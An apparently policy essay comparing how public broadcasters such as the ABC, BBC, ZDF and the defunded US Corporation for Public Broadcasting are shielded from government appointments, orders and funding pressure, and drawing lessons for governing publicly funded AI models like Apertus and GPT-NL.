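In Australia, an independent panel advertises vacancies on the ABC's board, assesses the candidates and gives ministers a shortlist. The government may appoint someone who is not on the list, but it must explain its reasons to parliament in writing. Politicians and senior political staff must wait at least 12 months after leaving those jobs before joining the board. American law instead limited party membership on the board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which used to distribute federal money to local stations. The president nominated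 its nine directors and the Senate confirmed them, and no more than five could belong to the same party. This kept one party from filling every seat, but it also encouraged people to think of the directors as Republicans or Democrats.

Secure appointments are of little use if a minister can dismiss directors at will. The ABC's Act allows the government to dismiss a non-executive director only for misbehaviour, incapacity or a few other fixed grounds such as bankruptcy, and not for disagreeing with the government. The American Act gave directors six-year terms but had no clear rule on whether the president could remove them early, and the question went to court in 2025.

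Long terms only partly limit how much of a board one government can appoint. If terms last L years and seats fall vacant at an even rate, a government that lasts T years fills T/L of them. Its share stays below half only if L is more than twice T. With four-year governments, terms would have to exceed eight years, and a government that won re-election would still fill most of the board. Terms that long are also awkward in AI, because a member chosen for technical knowledge in 2026 may know little about the models of 2034.

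For a public AI body, the Australian panel therefore looks more useful than very long terms. Its rules on conflicts of interest would have to cover companies as well as politics, since many people with the right expertise have worked for a large AI developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one later. The rules on dismissal should extend below the board to whoever approves the model charter and the post-training data, because that job is the closest AI equivalent to an editor-in-chief's.

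In Switzerland the cabinet appoints the members of the ETH Board and, on the Board's proposal, the presidents of the two universities. So ministers are several steps away from the people who train Apertus. That distance probably does a lot to protect their independence in practice, but it does not replace a rule on dismissal.

Another choice is whether managers should sit on the body that supervises them. BBC executives and non-executives have shared one board since 2017. Before that, a separate BBC Trust supervised the managers, and the green paper reports that some people think it was more independent in that role. For an AI body, the choice would matter most when a model was due for release, because if managers sat on the board, the scientists who had spent a year training the model would vote on whether it was ready.

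### Bans on government orders

In the Public Broadcasting Act of 1967, Congress specified that nothing in the relevant part of the Act authorises any federal department or official "to exercise any direction, supervision, or control" over public broadcasting. Officials therefore cannot treat a grant as permission to choose programmes. But the clause only limits what the Act authorises. It sets no penalty for an official who pressures a station anyway, and it left Congress free to take the money back, as it did in 2025.

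The BBC's charter requires each board member to exercise independent judgement, "neither seeking nor taking instructions from Government Ministers or any other person". The word "seeking" is useful because it covers a board member who calls the minister's office to ask what the minister would like. The Framework Agreement, however, allows the government to order the BBC not to broadcast particular material, though the BBC may tell its audience when it has received such an order. In 1988 ministers used an earlier version of this power to ban broadcasts of the voices of people speaking for Sinn Féin and several other Northern Irish organisations, and British broadcasters hired actors to read out their words.

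Australia's Act relies on disclosure. The ABC is "not subject to direction by or on behalf of the Government", apart from exceptions set out in the law. The main one lets the minister order the ABC to broadcast something "in the national interest". The minister must then explain the order to both houses of parliament within seven sitting days, and the ABC must report the broadcast in its annual report. If the minister sends the board a statement of government policy and asks it to take that policy into account, the board must consider the policy but does not have to follow it.

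The American flat ban works well when the government could have no honest reason for an order, as with an instruction to drop a critical documentary. The Australian disclosure rule works better when the government may sometimes have a good reason for an order, such as the need to broadcast a flood warning, because it allows the order and makes ministers answer for it.

An AI body needs both kinds of rule, but they would have to cover different decisions from those in broadcasting law. A ban on interfering with programmes would miss nearly everything that shapes a model. The AI clause would have to forbid government orders about which texts go into the pretraining data, what the model charter contains, which answers score well in post-training, what result a release test gives, and when the model is released.

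Governments will want an exception for security, and they will have a better case for it than they do with television. A ministry might learn that a model gives unusually good help with making a pathogen, and order the builder to withhold it. The order would have to come before release. Publishing the full reasons might tell people what to look for, so the Australian rule would need adjusting. The minister could immediately announce that an order existed and its legal basis, and give the details privately to a parliamentary committee that included the opposition.

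For every other order, a fully open model allows a check that a broadcaster cannot offer. The builder could publish the minister's instruction next to the change it made to the data or post-training examples. Outsiders could then compare the two and look for similar changes that no published order explains.

The statute needs a separate clause on contracts with government departments. It could let departments order whatever they like for their own copies of the model, but forbid any contract from affecting the version the public downloads.

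If the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) built the CanGPT that McKelvey has in mind, it would start with some protection, because Canada's Broadcasting Act promises the CBC "freedom of expression and journalistic, creative and programming independence". But no Canadian judge seems to have considered whether post-training a language model counts as journalism, creation or programming.

### Councils drawn from society, and the ZDF judgment

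German public broadcasters answer to councils whose members come from churches, trade unions, employers' associations, sports federations and many other groups. The law lists the groups, and most of them choose their own representatives. At ZDF, one of the two national television networks, the Television Council elects the director-general, sets guidelines for programmes and approves the budget. A smaller Administrative Council supervises the management and must approve the director-general's choice of editor-in-chief.

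In 2009 ZDF's director-general, Markus Schächter, wanted to renew the contract of Nikolaus Brender, who had been editor-in-chief since 2000. Roland Koch, the Christian Democratic premier of the state of Hesse, sat on the broadcaster's Administrative Council and led the opposition to Brender, citing falling audiences for its news programmes. Thirty-five professors of constitutional law protested in an open letter that politicians were trying to push out an independent journalist. In November the council split seven to seven, which left Schächter short of the nine votes he needed, and Brender lost his job.

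The German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, whose premier chaired ZDF's Administrative Council, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review the interstate treaty that governs ZDF, and Hamburg joined the case. On 25 March 2014 the court ruled that much of the treaty's section on the councils was unconstitutional and gave the states until the end of June 2015 to replace it.

The court based its reasoning on the Basic Law's guarantee of broadcasting freedom. That freedom exists so that people can form their opinions from a wide range of views, and a public broadcaster must therefore be organised to bring those views together. Council members represent the general public, not the groups that sent them. Politicians may take part because they bring their own viewpoints and because the states are responsible for setting broadcasting up. But they must never be able to dominate, because they compete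 for power and have an obvious interest in how the news covers them.

The court therefore ruled that people with links to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on each council. Governments must not have a decisive influence over who fills the remaining seats. All members must be free from instructions, and nobody may remove them early without a serious reason. The court also required a minimum of openness about the councils' work.

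ZDF's voting rules help explain the limit. Important decisions needed three fifths of the members, so a group with slightly more than two fifths of the seats could block them. State-linked members held enough seats to do this on both councils, with six of 14 on the Administrative Council and 34 of 77 on the Television Council. On the Administrative Council, the other eight members were one vote short of the nine required. The states then cut that council to 12 members, four of them state-linked. Três fifths of 12 rounds up to eight, so the other eight members can pass a decision without state-linked votes if they all agree.

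The court decided who counts as linked to the state by looking at what people do, not who pays them. It included ministers, members of parliament, senior political officials, elected local officials and people sent by the parties. It excluded members nominated by universities or the judiciary, even though the state pays their salaries. The professors who lead Apertus would be independent by this test, but a civil servant from an economics ministry who sat on the board of an AI project might well not be.

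Judge Andreas Paulus thought the ruling too mild and would have kept government representatives off the councils almost entirely. He had some reason to worry, because council members had long sorted themselves into informal "circles of friends", one close to the Christian Democrats and the other to the Social Democrats. A union official or a bishop's delegate can belong to a party without counting towards the one-third limit on state-affiliated members.

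The legislature still chooses which groups get a seat, but the court told it to include smaller groups and keep the list from becoming outdated. ZDF's Television Council now has 60 members. Lower Saxony sends one to represent Muslims, and Berlin sends one for the internet.

GPT-NL's Content Board is the closest equivalent to such a council in public AI, but it represents only one interest group, publishers and other data owners. A broader council might also include teachers, librarians, disabled people's organisations and speakers of minority languages, with ministers, officials and party representatives limited to a third of the seats. It could approve the model charter and elect the director, much as the Television Council approves guidelines and elects its director-general. It could leave the training to the scientists, since sixty people cannot supervise a training run.

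ZDF's council represents the households that pay for the broadcaster and make up most of its audience, but an open-weight model may have users all over the world. It isn't obvious whether AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus, should have a seat on a governing council in Zurich.

### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since 8 August 2025, requires EU member states to ensure that public broadcasters are "editorially and functionally independent" and impartially give audiences a range of information and opinions. These minimum standards apply directly in every member state, without first being written into national law.

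The most specific rules concern the people in charge. Member states must appoint a broadcaster's head or management board through an open procedure, using criteria set in advance, for a term long enough to make them independent in practice. They may be dismissed early "only exceptionally", when they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The government or council that dismisses them must notify them beforehand and give reasons, and they can challenge the decision in court. Funding must also be adequate and predictable. Each country must have an independent body, or some other mechanism free from government influence, to check that these rules are followed and publish what it finds.

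The rules on dismissal should stop a newly elected government from removing a broadcaster's managers as soon as it takes office. They offer less protection against a government willing to move slowly, because each country writes its own criteria for appointment and dismissal. They also don't protect the supervisory councils above the managers, so a government could change a council first and let it choose a director more favorable to the government when the current one's term ends.

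The Act does not protect the builders of public AI models such as GPT-NL and Amália, although their countries must follow it for their broadcasters. It applies to services whose main purpose is to provide programmes or press publications to the public under someone's editorial responsibility, and model weights are neither. The EU could get a similar effect without new legislation by writing the Act's rules on appointment and dismissal into its grant agreements, starting with any successor to OpenEuroLLM. A country that broke the rules would then have to explain itself to the EU when it next applied for money.

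An AI statute would also have to specify who can go to court to enforce its independence rules. The ABC's Act requires the board to maintain the corporation's independence, but makes that duty unenforceable in court. The ZDF case reached the Constitutional Court because German law lets a state government challenge such a treaty. Brender did not bring the case, and he did not get his job back. If a public AI body's statute gave the right to sue to a dismissed director, and also to any quarter of the council's members, enforcement would not depend on a sympathetic government.

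## Do those arrangements hold when a government turns against the broadcaster?

A government with a secure majority can usually get past these rules by changing them, as governments in Hungary, Poland and Slovakia have done since 2010. The rules still seem to make a real difference in ordinary times, when ministers want friendlier coverage but won't pass a new law to get it.

### How much difference the law makes

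*The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2009) compares 36 cases from democracies as different as Chile, Japan and Finland to find out why some governments bully their broadcasters and others leave them alone. It counts the main broadcasters of Italy and France twice because each had worked under two different laws.

Nobody can observe every decision in a newsroom, so Hanretty measured independence by what happened to the 266 people who had run these broadcasters. He borrowed the method from research on central banks. His score is

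I = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

where TOR is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays, and VUL is the share of changes of government that bring a new chief executive within six months. If chief executives last five years on average and one change of government in four brings a new one, the score is 1 − (0.20 + 0.25) / 2, or about 0.78.

Switzerland's broadcaster scored 0.96, the BBC 0.89 and Poland's TVP 0.75. Slovak television scored 0.39 and Hungarian television 0.36. No director-general of Hungarian television had served a full term, and six of the 14 had lasted less than a year.

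Hanretty also scored each country's law from 0 to 1. The score covers the length of terms, who appoints and dismisses the board and the managers, how politicians set the funding, and how often managers must report to ministers or parliament. He measured the strength of the journalistic profession more roughly, by newspaper circulation in 1975, because newspapers trained many broadcasters and set the standards of the trade.

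Legal protection and newspaper circulation both mattered. The laws in Hanretty's sample scored between 0.15 and 0.82, and his estimate implies that moving from the weakest to the strongest would raise a broadcaster's independence score by about 0.28, roughly the gap between Portugal's broadcaster and Canada's. If the law made no difference, a result this strong would turn up about one time in fifty. Doubling newspaper circulation would add about 0.09. Polarised parties and a partisan civil service had no significant effect, but when Hanretty included them in the calculation, the effect of the law shrank and was no longer statistically significant. He had only 36 cases, which is few for so many factors.

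Hanretty's figures imply that going from no legal protection to full protection would raise a broadcaster's independence score by 0.41. Actual scores run from 0.27 to 0.96, so his claim that this change would take a broadcaster from negligible to almost total independence is too strong. The figures also imply that a broadcaster in a formerly communist country scores about 0.2 lower than a Western one with the same law and newspaper circulation. He attributes this gap to communist governments having inflated circulation, which makes the journalism profession look stronger than it was.

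He argues that a protective law makes it harder for a minister to interfere, while professional journalists make interference less worthwhile, because a minister gains nothing by replacing one neutral editor with another.

The measure has weaknesses. A chief executive who pleases every government will keep the job and look independent. Hanretty thinks this is rare because only 12 of the 266 stayed for more than 12 years, but a compliant chief executive could also leave after six. The six-month limit also misses governments that act later. Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in May 2001, had to wait nine months for the board of Italy's broadcaster to finish its term. And politicians who pass protective laws might have left the broadcaster alone anyway.

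Spain has since provided a test. In 2006 it gave the board of its broadcaster, RTVE, six-year terms and had parliament choose the members. Hanretty predicted that RTVE's independence score would rise from 0.49 to 0.78, but the better law accounts for only about 0.12 of that rise. The rest comes from assuming that Spanish politicians would start to behave like politicians in other countries with similar laws. In 2012 a new government changed the rules by decree so that its own majority could choose RTVE's president without the opposition's votes.

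Hanretty also found, contrary to his expectation, that boards in the six countries he studied closely were more partisan where more parties had to agree on the members. The least partisan members came from systems that left the choice largely to the government. This counts against elaborate appointment rules, though countries may write them because their politicians already fight over the seats, so Australia needn't scrap its selection panel. But in a country where parties routinely share out public jobs, a similar panel might not change much by itself.

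In 2025 the British Academy published essays by specialists on public broadcasting in ten countries and the UK. The editors, Born and Lewis, report in *Public service media* that all the contributors want governments and parties to stay out of decisions on funding, senior appointments and operations. The essays also link public support to giving citizens a role. The Swiss broadcaster's roots in civil society helped it through two referendums. In Sweden, 57 per cent of people who call themselves clearly right-wing have high trust in Swedish Television, so a right-wing government that attacked the broadcaster would annoy many of its own voters. The essays are less useful on how to resist a hostile government, because none of the ten countries has recently had a takeover on the scale of Hungary's.

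Few of the world's state and public media outlets are independent. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Global Findings of State Media Monitor 2025 Published* (2025) classes 512 of 606 outlets in 170 countries as captured or controlled, meaning that governments or political interests dominate them. Only 19 meet its strictest test of independence. Many of the others are in dictatorships and never had a law protecting their independence, so these figures don't show how often such laws fail.

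The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) in Florence rates risks to a country's media from 0 to 100 per cent. It puts the risk to political independence, across private as well as public media, at 80 per cent in *Hungary 2026* (2026), 53 per cent in *Poland 2026* (2026) and 52 per cent in *Slovakia 2026* (2026). Poland and Slovakia score almost the same, although Polish ministers say they are undoing a political takeover of public television and Slovak ministers are accused of carrying one out.

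### Poland: fixed terms and a constitutional watchdog

Poland's constitution requires a National Broadcasting Council to protect free speech and the public interest in broadcasting. Until 2015 the council appointed the people who ran TVP, the public television company, to fixed terms.

The right-wing party Law and Justice won the election of October 2015. At the end of December its majority passed a short law that ended those terms at once and let the treasury minister choose the successors. The minister put Jacek Kurski, who had been a deputy culture minister in the same government, in charge of TVP. Law and Justice said that public television had served the previous government. That claim had some truth, since earlier governments had also placed their allies at TVP, but appointing Kurski did not solve the problem.

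The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that parliament could not exclude the National Broadcasting Council from these appointments. By then parliament had given the power to a new body with a governing-party majority, and that body kept it. A journalists' association counted more than 200 journalists who left or lost their jobs in the first year. Many viewers switched to private channels. International observers of the 2020 presidential election reported that TVP had campaigned for the incumbent, Andrzej Duda.

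When Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023, it could not easily pass a new media law because President Duda could still veto it. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used company law instead. The state owned all the shares in TVP, so he acted as the shareholder and dismissed the board. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day, and Law and Justice politicians occupied the building. After Duda vetoed money for public media, Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which let liquidators he chose run them.

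The courts did not settle the matter. Court officials at first refused to register the new board, but a judge later registered the liquidation. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the government. The government ignored the ruling, arguing that Law and Justice had filled the tribunal with improperly appointed judges. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Warsaw organisation that had criticised the earlier takeover, had serious doubts about Sienkiewicz's method.

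Tusk's government had a real grievance and no easy lawful remedy, but any later government can use the same method. Law and Justice now accuses TVP of favouring Tusk's side, and TVP gave some support to that charge in April 2025 when it helped stage a debate that the governing party's presidential candidate had proposed. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), summarising the European Commission's latest rule-of-law report, lists Poland among the countries still reforming their public media.

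A public AI body could have the same weakness. If the state sets it up as a company, the minister who holds the shares may be able to dismiss the board under ordinary company law, even if another statute gives the directors fixed terms. The founding statute would have to remove that power explicitly.

### Hungary: long terms and two-thirds majorities

Hungary had a poor system for overseeing public broadcasters before Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010. Political parties held and fought over seats on the supervisory boards. Orbán's party, Fidesz, could fairly call the system wasteful and political, as the quick turnover of directors in Hanretty's study suggests.

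Fidesz and its ally won two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the constitution without the opposition. Their new media laws moved most of the staff and assets of public television, radio and the national news agency into a single fund, MTVA, under a new Media Council. Fidesz's majority chose all five council members for nine-year terms. About a thousand people lost their jobs in 2011.

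Some staff resisted. In December 2011 two television journalists went on hunger strike after editors blurred a former president of the Supreme Court out of a news report. The broadcaster dismissed both journalists. The Constitutional Court struck down parts of the media laws that month but left the Media Council in place. In a 2019 recording later published by Radio Free Europe, an editor told staff that the institution did not support the opposition.

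Liberties, a European network of civil liberties groups, says public media were still a propaganda tool in the run-up to the 2026 election. Orbán lost that election, so control of public television did not make his government unbeatable, although it may have helped him stay in office for 16 years. In June the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group based in New York, urged the EU to support reform in Hungary (CPJ (2026)). But the term of the Media Council that Fidesz's majority chose in 2019 ran to 2028.

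Long terms of office and two-thirds majorities are the usual legal protections against government interference, but they also protect the appointees of any party that wins two thirds of the seats even once. A two-thirds rule for amending an AI body's independence clauses would therefore be safest in a country whose voting system rarely gives one party that many seats.

Sweden's parliament must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Applying the same rule to changes in an AI statute would normally require a constitutional basis, but it would give voters a chance to react before a change took effect. It would also slow down a new government trying to repair the damage its predecessor had done.

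### Slovakia: abolition instead of dismissal

Ľuboš Machaj became director-general of RTVS, Slovakia's public broadcaster, in 2022 for a five-year term. Prime Minister Robert Fico returned to office in October 2023. His government could not remove Machaj just for running news it disliked, so it abolished RTVS.

In June 2024, 78 of parliament's 150 members voted to replace RTVS with a new broadcaster, STVR, which took over its staff, buildings and channels. Machaj lost his job when RTVS was abolished on 1 July. A new nine-member council chooses the director-general. Parliament elects five of the council's members and the culture minister appoints the other four.

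Fico and his culture minister, Martina Šimkovičová, said that RTVS was biased against the government. A group of RTVS's own journalists had criticised it too, complaining publicly in 2018 about political pressure under a director whom an earlier parliament had chosen, and several of them left. But a government that objects to particular programmes can complain to Slovakia's media regulator, which rules on whether broadcasters have been objective. Abolishing RTVS removed its director without anyone having to prove bias.

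Staff wore black on air, and thousands of people marched in Bratislava. The government had softened its first draft after criticism at home and from Brussels, so the protests probably had some effect on the wording, but Machaj still lost his job. Opposition politicians challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, but it still took effect.

The European Media Freedom Act's rule on early dismissal might have helped him, but it began to apply 13 months too late. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by replacing its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority before his term ended. A broadcaster's director could argue that the same reasoning applies to the Media Freedom Act. But the Hungarian commissioner did not get his post back, and by the time a court rules, a new director may have been in charge for two years. The European Audiovisual Observatory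 reports that the European Commission remains concerned about public media in Slovakia, Czechia and Lithuania.

An AI statute could address this by requiring that, if parliament replaces the body, the director and council move to the successor for the rest of their terms. Parliament could repeal that clause too, but ministers would then have to admit that they were removing people and not just reorganising an institute.

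### The BBC: political appointees and a real mistake

The BBC's 2025 crisis, in which no minister dismissed anyone, tested what happens when a broadcaster has made a serious mistake and politicians chose some of the people who must judge it.

A week before the 2024 American presidential election, the BBC's *Panorama* programme broadcast a documentary about Donald Trump. It included a 12-second clip of Trump's speech to supporters on 6 January 2021, before they attacked the Capitol. The makers had joined two remarks made 55 minutes apart. The BBC later admitted that this gave the mistaken impression of a direct call for violence, according to *BBC Loses Long-Shot Appeal to Throw Out Trump Defamation Lawsuit* (2026).

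The public heard about the edit a year later, when *The Daily Telegraph* published a memo by Michael Prescott, a former outside adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. Prescott also alleged bias in the BBC's Arabic service and in its coverage of transgender issues. The committee had discussed the Trump clip months earlier, but the BBC had not corrected it. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November 2025.

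Some journalists called this a coup and blamed Robbie Gibb, a board member and former Conservative adviser who also sat on the standards committee. Gibb rejected the charge. Born and Lewis trace the argument to the appointment system. Two days after the resignations, Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, told MPs that people were worried about bias on the most contentious subjects, the board's ability to govern and, above all, accuracy (Parallel Parliament's *BBC Leadership* (2025)). She called Gibb and Prescott to give evidence, and Prescott told the committee he did not think the BBC was institutionally biased.

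Prescott was right about the clip, and the BBC should have corrected it long before a newspaper forced it to act. His wider charges are harder to judge, because a list of bad examples doesn't show how often they occur. No one has proved that Gibb organised the resignations, but his presence on the board made it easy to dismiss a sound complaint as a political attack. A board without political appointees might have dealt with the complaint faster and with less suspicion about motives.

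Matt Brittin, Davie's successor, told MPs in July that the BBC still reached 94 per cent of adults every week and remained the country's most trusted news provider, although only 80 per cent of households paid the licence fee (Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). The BBC has asked the government for a clearly defined and transparent process for choosing board members, including the chair.

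Trump sued the BBC in Florida in December 2025 for $10 billion, more than the corporation's annual income. The BBC has apologised for the edit but denies defaming him. On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, a Trump appointee, allowed the defamation claim to proceed and dismissed a second claim under Florida's law on unfair business practices, as the American network ABC News reports in *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). Kuntz did not rule on whether the BBC had defamed Trump.

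The BBC then asked a federal appeals court in Atlanta to overrule him. Three judges, appointed by Trump, Joe Biden and Barack Obama, refused on 1 December. Appeals courts rarely step in so early, so the refusal is little indication of who will win. Another judge had set a provisional trial date of 15 February 2027 (Lawless (2026), in *Trump's lawsuit against the BBC will to go to trial in 2027*).

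The BBC's charter could not have prevented the lawsuit, because a charter restrains only the broadcaster's own government. A public AI body whose model people can download anywhere would be open to similar claims. It might need insurance or a guaranteed legal budget so that it wouldn't have to ask a minister for help if a foreign leader sued.

### What an AI body would lack

The rules held best at ZDF, where the German states obeyed a court applying a constitution that no party could change alone. In Poland, Law and Justice could not amend the constitution, but the government ignored the Constitutional Tribunal's ruling. In Hungary, Fidesz could amend the constitution by itself. In Slovakia, an ordinary majority was enough to abolish RTVS. Protecting a broadcaster therefore requires a law that no single majority can change and courts that the government obeys.

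Opposition from staff and viewers also helps protect a broadcaster, though less than broadcasters might hope. Protests in Bratislava and a hunger strike in Budapest did not stop governments that had enough votes in parliament. Such opposition does more to deter a government that depends on coalition partners, or one whose own supporters like the broadcaster, as in Sweden.

A public AI body would start with much less of this support. Viewers notice when a familiar presenter disappears or the evening news changes. Most Apertus users reach it through software that someone else built, and many may not know the model's name. If a Swiss minister replaced the people in charge of post-training, protests by thousands of people in Bern seem unlikely.

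AI research is also a younger and smaller profession than journalism. Journalists have unions, codes of conduct and a habit of reporting on interference with their own work. AI researchers share some scientific norms, such as publishing their methods, but they have no settled rule on what to do when a funder asks them to make a model's answers about the prime minister more favourable. The best researchers can easily find better-paid jobs elsewhere, so they may leave rather than resist.

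Hanretty's explanation also suggests that a government could change a public model more easily than a broadcaster. Professional journalists protect a broadcaster partly because a minister would have to replace so many of them to change the news. Law and Justice replaced more than 200 at Poland's public media in a year, and the Hungarian broadcasters cut about a thousand staff. A public model's post-training may be done by a few dozen people or fewer. A minister could change the model's answers by replacing two or three managers, and the rest of the institute might carry on as before.

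Open weights give researchers one advantage that the Polish and Slovak journalists did not have. When the government took over TVP, the journalists who left could not take the channel with them. If a government took over a public AI body, its former staff could download the last version they trusted and keep developing it elsewhere, if the licence allowed it and someone paid for the computers. A university in another country could do the same. The government would therefore have less to gain from a takeover, but it could still decide which version its schools and offices used.

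## How can money be supplied without giving the funder control?

A minister who can't dismiss a broadcaster's director can still cut the broadcaster's budget, or hint at a cut while reporters are working on an awkward story. The protection a funding system gives depends largely on how often the government sets the amount and whether it must give a reason.

### Six ways to pay

British households need a licence, which costs £180 a year, to watch live television on any channel or use the BBC's iPlayer. The government sets the price and has used that power to pass costs on to the BBC, so the fee is not fully independent of the Treasury even though viewers pay it. In 2015, after about a week of private talks, the BBC agreed to take over the cost of free licences for people over 75, which was expected to reach roughly £750 million a year.

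Germany replaced its licence fee in 2013 with a **household levy**, which people pay whether or not they own a television. The levy raised about €8.72 billion in 2025, only €20 million less than the year before, according to dpa-AFX's *Erträge aus Rundfunkbeitrag sinken um 20 Millionen Euro* (2026). It is stable because nobody can avoid it by switching to Netflix. But it is a flat charge, so apart from people on certain benefits, low earners pay as much as high earners.

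In *Public Service Media & the Digital Challenge*, Doyle, Boyle and Barr recommend a levy for Britain because they think the number of people willing to buy a licence is falling irreversibly. They consider a levy compatible with independence if a separate body oversees the yearly adjustments and each settlement lasts several years. Without those conditions, a minister could freeze a levy as easily as a licence fee.

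An **earmarked tax** can be fairer than a licence fee. Sweden has charged 1 per cent of income, up to a ceiling, since 2019. France abolished its licence fee in 2022 and now gives its broadcasters a share of VAT that parliament can change in any budget. An **annual grant** is the weakest arrangement, even when a government promises the money several years ahead. Australia usually plans the ABC's funding three years at a time, but in 2014 Tony Abbott's government cut it by 254 million Australian dollars over five years, despite his election promise not to cut it.

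With an **endowment**, the government pays once and the body funds itself from the investment returns. If the body can safely spend 4 per cent of the capital each year, the endowment must be 25 times the body's annual budget. Replacing the BBC's licence income would take an endowment of about £95 billion, which no British government will provide. **Commercial income** gives ministers no say unless government departments are the main customers, as they might well be for an AI developer.

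| Source of money | Stability | Fairness | Government's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | Falls as people stop watching live television | Flat charge; people who don't watch can avoid it | Sets the price |
| Household levy | High | Usually flat, with exemptions | Sets or blocks the rate |
| Earmarked tax | Moves with incomes or spending | Can rise with income | Can change the rate or divert the money |
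| Annual grant | Low | As fair as the tax system | Decides again every year |
| Endowment | High, if investments do well | As fair as the taxes that paid for it | Little once it has paid |
| Commercial income | Depends on customers | People who can't pay may go without | Little, unless the state is a big customer |

### How Germany sets the levy

The specialists in the British Academy's comparison want political parties kept out of funding decisions, and Germany has the most elaborate system for doing that. Broadcasters first register how much money they need for the next four years. A commission known by its German initials, KEF, then checks the request. Each of the 16 states appoints one of KEF's members, who include auditors, lawyers, media economists and a broadcasting engineer.

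KEF asks whether the spending falls within the broadcasters' legal task and whether they could do the same work for less. It may not reject a programme because KEF's members think the programme is bad. It divides any shortfall it accepts among the people who pay and recommends a monthly rate. For 2021 to 2024, the broadcasters said they were about €3 billion short, and KEF accepted roughly half of that.

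The states make the final decision through a treaty that all 16 state parliaments must approve. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the states may depart from KEF's figure only for reasons unrelated to programming, chiefly that households could not afford the fee. The ruling also requires the states to explain those reasons well enough for a court to check them.

In 2020 KEF recommended raising the levy from €17.50 to €18.36 a month. Fifteen states agreed. In Saxony-Anhalt, Christian Democrat members of parliament and the far-right AfD opposed the rise. Together they had enough votes to defeat it, but doing so would have broken up the Christian Democrats' coalition with the Social Democrats and Greens. The state's premier, Reiner Haseloff, withdrew the bill in December, and the treaty to raise the levy failed.

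The broadcasters complained to the Constitutional Court, which ruled for them in July 2021. It held that broadcasting freedom includes a right to enough money for the task set by law. The states share responsibility for providing that money, so one state cannot refuse alone, and Saxony-Anhalt had given no adequate reason. Its politicians had wanted the broadcasters to reform first, but the court said states may not withhold money for the existing task to force a reform. They may instead pass a law giving broadcasters less to do, and then pay them less. The court itself put the €18.36 rate into effect until the states could agree on a new treaty.

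That ruling has not ended the disputes. KEF recommended €18.94 from January 2025, but this time several states refused to agree (Jäckel 2026, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz*). ARD, the network of regional broadcasters, and ZDF went back to court. Early in 2026 KEF lowered its recommendation to €18.64 from 2027, but the states have not adopted that either. In June the judges heard arguments on whether KEF may lower its figure, and whether states violate broadcasting freedom when they ignore it.

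The court now expects to rule in the first quarter of 2027, after postponing its decision from 2025 and then from 2026, according to SatelliFax's *Bericht* (2026). Until then the levy stays at €18.36. At the 2025 rate of income, the missing 58 cents a month is worth about €275 million a year, so the broadcasters will have lost about €550 million by the end of 2026. The states have also discussed a system in which a rise takes effect unless enough of them object, but a few states have blocked that system.

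KEF makes it hard for a government to punish a broadcaster openly, because politicians must argue about costs. It offers much less protection against a government that fails to act. An AI law could let the commission's funding figure take effect automatically unless parliament votes against it and publishes its reasons, an idea the German states have so far failed to adopt.

### Congress takes back its money

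In January 1967, a commission set up by the Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic foundation, proposed funding American public broadcasting through an earmarked tax on sales of television sets, so that the money would not depend on the yearly budget. Congress chose yearly budgets anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026), Congress tried to fix this in 1975 by approving the money two years ahead, after President Gerald Ford's White House had suggested five. The extra time was supposed to keep programme decisions separate from budget politics.

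In June 2025 President Donald Trump asked Congress to cancel all of the nearly $1.1 billion due to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting over the next two budget years. Fortune (2025) reported that in July the Senate agreed by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213. Advance funding had protected the corporation for fifty years only because no Congress had chosen to take the money back.

The board of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting voted on 5 January 2026 to dissolve the corporation, presenting this as a way to protect the integrity of public media, according to MPR News' *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026). The board could have kept it going as a shell in the hope of a friendlier Congress. The dissolution ended the lawsuits over whether Trump could dismiss the corporation's directors, so no court issued a final ruling on that question.

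The effects of the federal funding cuts varied with how much each station had relied on federal money. Station grants from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting supplied 10.6 per cent of public television's revenue in 2024 and 6 per cent of public radio's. Oregon Public Broadcasting lost about 9 per cent of its budget and told its members that they had made up the first year's loss (OPB, 2026). KSUT, a rural station in the Four Corners region of the Southwest, lost 20 per cent (Folkenflik, 2026, *A year after Trump funding cuts, public media finds support from audiences*). NPR's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* cites a count of more than 500 public media staff across the country who lost their jobs in the year after the cuts. Most stations stayed open because they had many sources of income, but those with the fewest alternatives to federal money were often in places with little other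 local news.

In a separate dispute, Trump issued an executive order on 1 May 2025 telling the corporation and all federal agencies to stop funding NPR and PBS, the national radio and television networks, because he considered their coverage biased. Both networks sued. On 31 March 2026 Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the order violated the First Amendment, since the government may not use its money "to punish or suppress disfavored expression". He permanently barred agencies from carrying it out, and the government did not appeal, according to the ACLU of DC's *National Public Radio v. Trump & Public Broadcasting System v. Trump*.

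The ruling does not affect Congress's decision to withdraw the money (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump executive order targeting NPR, PBS is unconstitutional, judge rules*). It leaves a later Congress free to restore the funding, and it protects local stations that want to spend federal money on NPR programmes (Michigan Public, *Federal judge finds Trump violated free speech by ordering NPR defunded*, 2026). But the ruling came 11 months after the order, when the corporation no longer existed.

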